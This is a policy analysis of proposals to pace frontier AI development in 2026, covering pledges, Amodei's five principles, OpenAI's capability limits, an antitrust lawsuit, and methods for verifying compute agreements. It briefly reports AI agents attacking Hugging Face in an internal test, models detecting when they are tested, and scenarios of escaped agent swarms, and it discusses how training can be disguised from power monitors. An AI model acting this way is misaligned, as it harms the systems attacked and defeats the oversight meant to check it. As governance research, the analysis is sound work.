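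Conditional pledges carry a legal risk in the United States as well. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if its own model reaches a certain level of danger, it will add specified protections or stop until it has them. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm goes at full speed below the threshold and slows down when it gets there. The company gives up nothing until the danger appears, and it doesn't have to wait for its rivals to agree.

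The effect of Anthropic's recent rules depends heavily on their wording. Anthropic waits 14 days before using new frontier models in research, but exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The length of the wait is precise, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches describes a hold on the general release of some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. It would be much clearer when that hold should end if Anthropic published the detection rate it required and let an outsider measure it.

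Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. thezvi doubts that the company would know when it had reached that point. A promise this broad could cover dangers that nobody has thought to measure, but staff and regulators have no definite standard to hold the company to.

An if-then commitment is most believable when outsiders run the test, the company has published the required response in advance, and breaking the promise carries a heavy penalty. Even then, the test can miss a danger, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. The company can also change its promise as the trigger gets close, when keeping it is hardest. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, well before it had to find out how damaging a long pause would be.

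## Pledges, antitrust law and mandatory rules

A company can change a pledge it wrote itself. Between July and November 2026, people inside the leading companies made four public proposals for something firmer than voluntary pledges, and six companies signed an agreement at the White House. The proposals differ mainly in who would have to slow down and what would happen to a company that didn't.

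### From the employees' statement to the White House Accord

The first proposal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short statement by employees of frontier developers. Its only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,171 signatories of an early version included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

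The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which could be valuable by itself in an assurance game.

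Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thought an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

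His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer accepts them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

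Anthropic committed itself to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little.

Embedded evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a developer follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. thezvi thinks trade secrets have kept Anthropic and OpenAI from giving evaluators all the access the companies promised. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons, according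 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Readers of METR's report therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei later described it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation. Gan points out that the accord does not limit the speed of research.

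### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, with an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI give the details of its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. It also has to disclose serious incidents.
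2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release or stop the developer from training or using it.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to accept them.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a developer cannot use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
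5. **Pacing.** The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not improved to match.

Many safety rules apply only when a company releases a product. The first two principles would also cover unreleased models, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. A fixed wait becomes more important as AI gets faster. For example, suppose one model takes 120 days to build its successor, each later model takes half as long as the one before, and nobody else does capability research during the wait.

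| Time to build each successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
| Second | 60 days | 74 days | 150 days |
| Third | 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| Fourth | 15 days | 29 days | 105 days |
| Total | 225 days | 281 days | 585 days |

A 14-day wait adds about 12 per cent to the first step but almost doubles the fourth. A 90-day wait always gives people at least three months to study a model before it helps to build another. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

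Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. Amodei admits this is much less than he proposes for the law, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen it. Mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

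Developers might also avoid the proposed wait, which applies to a model that is "much more capable", by making several smaller improvements, none large enough to trigger it. The fifth principle could close this loophole because it is based on a model's total capability rather than the size of the latest jump. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but depend on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Amodei does not propose specific thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

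He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

### OpenAI's rising limits

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers limit how far AI can surpass people, and raise the limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They argued that people might lose control of an AI that is far beyond their understanding, even if it tries to do what they want.

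The plan builds on an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

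OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The other evaluations are essential because developers can make a model much more capable after pre-training, by giving it better tools or more reinforcement learning, without improving the base model's perplexity. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the whole proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

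OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Common standards would let it be careful without falling behind. Amodei wants a law to solve this problem, while OpenAI relies on developers to agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

OpenAI also presents its limits as a way to "maximize human empowerment", but they would do little to keep human labour necessary, because an AI can replace an accountant without being better than one. Amodei's five principles don't address jobs either, so developers could adopt both plans in full and still automate as much work as their customers would pay for.

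The initiatives also bind different people:

| Initiative | Whom it binds now | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic and OpenAI, through their own pledges on evaluators | Damage to reputation |
| White House Accord | Its six signatories, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law | Under such a law, the authorities could block training, use or release |
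| OpenAI's rising limits | Nobody, unless developers agree | Whatever the agreement provides |

### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits such agreements between competitors. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend them by showing they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

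An agreement to slow AI development could look like a limit on output, since customers would get new models later than under competition. The companies might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

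A safety standard is easier to defend. Developers that agree to run the same test for dangerous behaviour can still compete on price, quality and speed. The difference becomes less clear if the standard also bars developers from continuing until they pass. If the necessary safeguards take a year to develop, such a standard could delay every company by a year. OpenAI's thresholds might have this effect.

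*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how the legal risk depends on who makes the decision. It sets out four ways for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities:

1. Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.
3. Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one of their models fails.
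4. The law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The antitrust problem arises mainly in the second and third versions, because they rely on an agreement between competitors. The first involves no such agreement, and in the fourth the companies are obeying the law. The second and third would otherwise be attractive because they could start before any legislature acted and would bind more than one company.

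### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

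The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down, but they call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if its most powerful developers control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports, but they oppose letting rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

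To win, the plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. A company is allowed to slow down on its own, even after watching a rival do so. The complaint alleges that the coordination began with the July statement and mostly took place on 12 September, when the four leaders endorsed pacing. Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract, and it is unclear exactly what any of the leaders agreed to do.

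The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that subscribers lost anything. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the following weeks, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The plaintiffs could reply that they would have received better models without the agreement. But if the companies prove they hardly slowed down, they will also show that their September statements achieved little.

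### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei expected talks between the companies to run into legal trouble, so in his September essay he suggested that the government mediate them, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

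They may both be right, because they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI can each invite evaluators without agreeing on anything. A joint limit on the speed of research would require an agreement, and Amodei had described some of the coordination in his second step as "legally challenging". Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the verified, coordinated pause that Anthropic was then suggesting.

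The uncertainty can also discourage safer kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories that working with a competitor could attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what current law allows. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also proposes that Congress create safe harbours, which protect companies from liability for specified kinds of cooperation.

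The agencies could publish guidance quickly, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. The subscribers could continue their case even if the government approved of the companies' talks. Congress could protect the companies by passing an exemption, or it could set the limit itself, in which case they would not need an agreement. This is a practical argument for the law Amodei later proposed, and it applies even if companies keep their promises.

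If an antitrust exemption let executives meet to discuss how fast to train their models, they could also discuss prices or how to divide up customers. A narrow exemption could reduce this risk by covering only listed subjects and requiring a government official to attend.

### What existing laws require

Several governments already regulate frontier developers, mainly through testing and disclosure.

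| Law | Main duties | Penalties and powers | Direct limit on speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to restrict or withdraw a model | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
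| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers over these models, it could keep a dangerous one off the European market, and the threat might make a developer test more carefully. But the developer could go on selling the model elsewhere and start training the next one. Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would go further by restricting how soon a developer could use a model in research and whether it could train a more capable one.

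Disclosure laws also depend on what companies choose to write. thezvi points out that Anthropic has one safety framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate one for its own decisions. He thinks a company could produce an acceptable risk report without taking the exercise seriously. Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, that transparency was no longer enough and that governments had to do more.

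A federal law could override, or preempt, state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In June Anthropic accepted preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework and covered only specific safety functions. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill by Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws. In a November essay, Amodei opposed preemption in most areas and said that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI argues that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes. The text of the bills Anthropic supports is better evidence of what it wants than Amodei's essay.

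### Regulatory capture and protected profits

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that help it. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheaper copies. They could make the process so expensive that no copies reached the market.

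The cost of complying makes this a serious objection. Suppose audits, evaluators and lawyers cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue of $65 billion, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a challenger earning $500 million. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

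Amodei answers that the law would exempt smaller companies. This would protect most start-ups, but a start-up would lose the exemption just as it became able to compete with Anthropic. The government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for evaluations or charging fees in proportion to revenue. Amodei also insists that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. This counts against the accusation of regulatory capture, because an industry that had captured its regulator would probably ask for protection from lawsuits.

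According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point of the plan because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government could use the power to stop a company's training run to punish a critic or help a friend. Amodei does want the authorities to follow a clear procedure. A right of appeal to a court and published reasons for every decision would help prevent abuse.

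Companies could also benefit from a slowdown without any help from regulators. If they all agreed to train new models less often, they could save billions of dollars while their customers kept paying. In Gan's model, the rule that makes the companies safest also maximises their joint profit, so their support for a limit does not show whether they want safety or money. A limit is more reassuring if an independent agency sets it and can tighten it against the companies' wishes. Doubts about the companies' motives therefore apply more to OpenAI's plan, which relies on agreement between them, than to Amodei's. However, Amodei's plan carries a greater risk of regulatory capture because it gives so much power to an agency.

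### Losing ground to China

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Two 90-day waiting periods would use up a six-month lead if research stopped completely during both. If the United States then fell behind, a government with less concern for safety or freedom might control the most powerful AI.

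Researchers would not stop completely, because the waiting period restricts only the newest model. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might progress more slowly with fewer advances to copy. Amodei mainly replies that the United States has other ways to protect its lead. He would combine the law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. According to thezvi, he also supports three bills on chip controls. Thezvi agrees with him that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

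This reply makes his third step more difficult, because China is less likely to trust a safety agreement from a country that is openly trying to keep it behind. Chinese state media described the September proposal as a response to Chinese competition. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily compared it to a club that had written its rules before saying who could join, and objected that a framework could hardly be global without China. Trump was also dismissive at first, and called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX".

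The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

These arrangements do not require either country to slow down or let the other inspect its laboratories. On 30 November Amodei was still praising the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, so his third step had not gone much further than an agreement to communicate. The hotline could still help in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack, and China would have less reason to retaliate.

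## Technology for checking that an agreement is kept

The new hotline lets Washington and Beijing exchange messages, but neither government can use it to find out what the other country's laboratories are training. Companies also have difficulty verifying each other's pauses and delays.

The parties to an agreement to slow down would have to verify how much computing power each of them has, how much of it goes to training, and whether the models each uses internally have passed the agreed tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt or limit AI development, gives much the same list in its *Summary* (2026).

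Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the job into four checks:

1. The party really did the computing that it declared.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The party's known data centres did no other large job.
4. The party has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that are large enough to matter.

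A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a party that wants to cheat needs only one gap. If three checks would each catch 95 per cent of the violations they cover and a fourth would catch 20 per cent, a careful cheat would choose a violation covered by the fourth and escape detection four times out of five.

### Proof without disclosure

A complete record of a training run includes the code, the data and the model's weights, which is everything a rival needs to copy the model. Each party wants to see the other's records but keep its own secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, points out that a scheme that works for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

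Harack and colleagues propose two tools that work together. One is a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but changing the file would change the string. A developer can hand over the string today and the file later, and the verifier (the party doing the checking) can confirm that nobody altered the file in between.

The developer would hand over the file only inside a neutral data centre that both parties build, inspect and guard. Computers there would run the agreed checks and release a short result, such as pass or fail. The developer would control what leaves the building, and the verifier would make sure the computers ran the checks as agreed and reported the results accurately.

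### Counting and locating chips

One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could therefore trace most new chips through the records of a few suppliers. Under a chip register, owners would report every chip they hold and every sale, and inspectors would visit data centres to count a random sample.

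*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Satellites can detect large buildings and their heat, but cannot easily distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

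The time a chip takes to reply to a signal could also help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down its position. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise a different device could answer for it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

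A register is cheap compared with the chips it covers, but chips sold before it existed are hard to include. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments would have to decide whether to track those too. Even a perfect register shows only where the chips are, not what they are used for.

### Power and site monitoring

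When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this cycle even though its length drifts.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At 288 checks a day, a compliant data centre would still set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a day's readings can cut false alarms to one in 1,000 checks.

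Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to disguise training. The best one hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a day. The disguise made the model learn less efficiently, so training in small-scale tests needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a run that normally takes three months would take about six to 11 months on the same chips.

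These results are promising for a simple meter that the data centre's operator does not control. However, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and their method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The paper reports 95 per cent accuracy for classifiers that also use data on network traffic and how heavily the chips are used.

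Tests on undisguised workloads can overstate how well a monitoring method detects training that someone is trying to hide. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which readings from the chips identified undisguised training 98.2 per cent of the time, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time in the hardest disguised cases.

Inspectors could instead make large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training needs. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this limit.

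### Signed records from secure hardware

A chip can keep a record of the computations it runs. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software, which can sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

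Signed records would give the most detailed view of any technical method if the chips are secure. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own security technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD. A government might also distrust a chip that its rival designed or manufactured. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed, so the chips might have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

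A separate device can avoid some of these problems. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in an enclosure designed to detect tampering. It can check what the AI chip is doing against what the operator declared, or restrict which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Close monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

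*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the data centre's boundary that would record a commitment and a time for all incoming and outgoing traffic. The operator would later have to show that its declared work explains that traffic. The design does not cover hidden data centres.

Some of these tools can enforce rules as well as check them. A FlexHEG could disable a chip used to break the rules, but whoever controlled the devices could threaten to shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

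### Re-running the work and proving it mathematically

During training, a developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model. A verifier can pick a snapshot at random, repeat the next stretch of training in the neutral data centre, and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. Repeating a small sample takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, and it can confirm the code, the data and the size of the model.

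This method requires a detailed record and computers that both parties trust. If the verifier uses the same kind of chip as the developer, a hidden flaw in the chip's design could affect both results. Simulating the chip on trusted hardware avoids that problem, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation takes about 10,000 times as much computing. Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer may be able to fabricate a record that passes simple checks, so the verifier needs further tests.

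A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the calculation. It would remove the need to repeat any of the work. Commitments are quick to produce, but these proofs take many times as much computing as the calculation itself. Even if the overhead were only a hundredfold, a cluster that trained a model in three months would need 25 years to prove that the training was done correctly. These proofs are therefore more practical for small calculations than for a whole frontier training run. Scher and Thiergart also use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any check that keeps the developer's secrets, including a re-run in a neutral data centre.

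### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments do not need new technology to start checking an agreement. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories. They could read internal messages, code and computing records, question staff and enter data centres, but could not change anything. Companies already log most of this information for their own use.

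Inspectors could enforce rules that are hard to check with a meter, such as a ban on AI doing research without people. They would resemble the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host, except that some would work for a rival government. Suppliers' records would still have to show that there were no large projects elsewhere.

The plan gives up most of the secrecy that the technical methods are designed to protect. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and spying. But occasional leaks are less useful to a rival than permanent access. If the agreement collapsed, each country would resume competing with knowledge of the other's best methods. Developers are also trying to stop these leaks, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its delay.

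Whistleblowers need less access. Under the programmes Baker and colleagues describe, employees would see some of their employer's claims to the verifier and could report false ones anonymously. They would regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, so an employer could not easily stop them from speaking. Rewards could encourage reports, and Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to people who expose their own government.

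Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. As AI takes over more research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become less reliable while the need for it grows.

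### One training run, from chips to model

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 H100s and declares a training run of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) that took 44 days. A verifier could check it in five steps:

1. Suppliers' records show that 10,000 chips went to the site, and inspectors compare a sample of them with the register. Scher and Thiergart put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so these should use about 13. A meter reading near that figure makes a large number of extra chips unlikely.
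2. The verifier estimates what the chips could have done. If each can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 of them can do about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 44 days.
3. That leaves a third of the capacity unexplained, enough for a secret run half the size of the declared one. There may be an innocent reason, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart use the same two totals to illustrate this problem. The verifier can find out by measuring how many operations the developer's code really performs.
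4. The developer has already filed a commitment to a snapshot at the end of each of 1,000 equal segments. The verifier re-runs 60 random segments in the neutral data centre, using about 6 per cent of the original computing. If the developer had faked 50 segments, the chance of picking at least one would be about 96 per cent. The verifier also confirms that training began from random numbers, so the developer cannot present an existing model as a new one.
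5. The commitment to the last snapshot has to match the model that takes the safety tests and the model that the company then uses.

The sample is good at catching large violations, but it has only a 6 per cent chance of including any one segment. A developer could also change the model slightly after the tests, so the verifier would have to repeat the last step while the model was in use. None of the steps makes the safety tests themselves more reliable.

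### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and introduce if governments wanted it as urgently as the United States wanted security after the September 2001 attacks. They had low confidence in most of their estimates.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year |
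| Slow connections between groups of chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Sensors for power and network traffic | 1 to 3 years |
| Confidential computing for safety tests | 1 to 4 years |
| Re-running a sample of training | 1 to 5 years |
| Neutral data centre | 1 to 6 years |
| Location checks using timed signals | 2 to 4 years |
| FlexHEG devices | 2 to 5 years |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought devices separate from the AI chips might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years. Baker and colleagues expected that a party could get around most of the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

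These estimates count from the start of a serious effort, so the methods are not necessarily closer now than when the estimates were made. The engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the work under way in August 2026. Amodo was building a pilot that records network traffic and repeats calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes its results, including the failures. The largest AI projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so a successful test on one rack would still leave a great deal to do.

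Choussat and Khoja's optimism is compatible with the longer estimates because they assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart also think inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A national regulator with a legal right to enter American companies could therefore begin checking compliance much sooner than two rival governments that insist on secrecy. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before an agreement requires them.

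### What counting computing power misses

If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a developer that kept to a limit of 10^25 operations could, after three years, build a model that would once have needed 8 × 10^25. The verifier would correctly report that the developer had kept to the limit, but the limit would no longer have its original effect. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres.

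Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They think it could monitor the most advanced models while governments and companies prepare defences against what those models can do.

Research on better algorithms is also harder to detect than the training runs that use them. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but researchers can test many ideas with far fewer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, so it would be difficult to enforce by counting chips alone. Inspectors and whistleblowers might discover forbidden research, but a small, loyal team could keep it secret.

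Counting training runs also does not show how a company uses a finished model, which Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict. A power meter might show that a data centre was running models instead of training them, but not whether the models were answering customers or designing their successors. To check that, a verifier would need records of the work each model did, or inspectors who could see how staff used the models.

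### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent. In both cases, rivals want to limit something dangerous without revealing how theirs works, and the technology depends on something physical that is difficult to make, either enriched uranium and plutonium or advanced chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could carry over to AI. For example, data centres could have sealed cameras and checks that the building's design leaves no room for secret work, both of which the agency already uses.

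Better verification has also made agreements possible. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with helping the United States and the Soviet Union reach their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. American and Russian inspectors later counted warheads at each other's bases, even when relations were poor.

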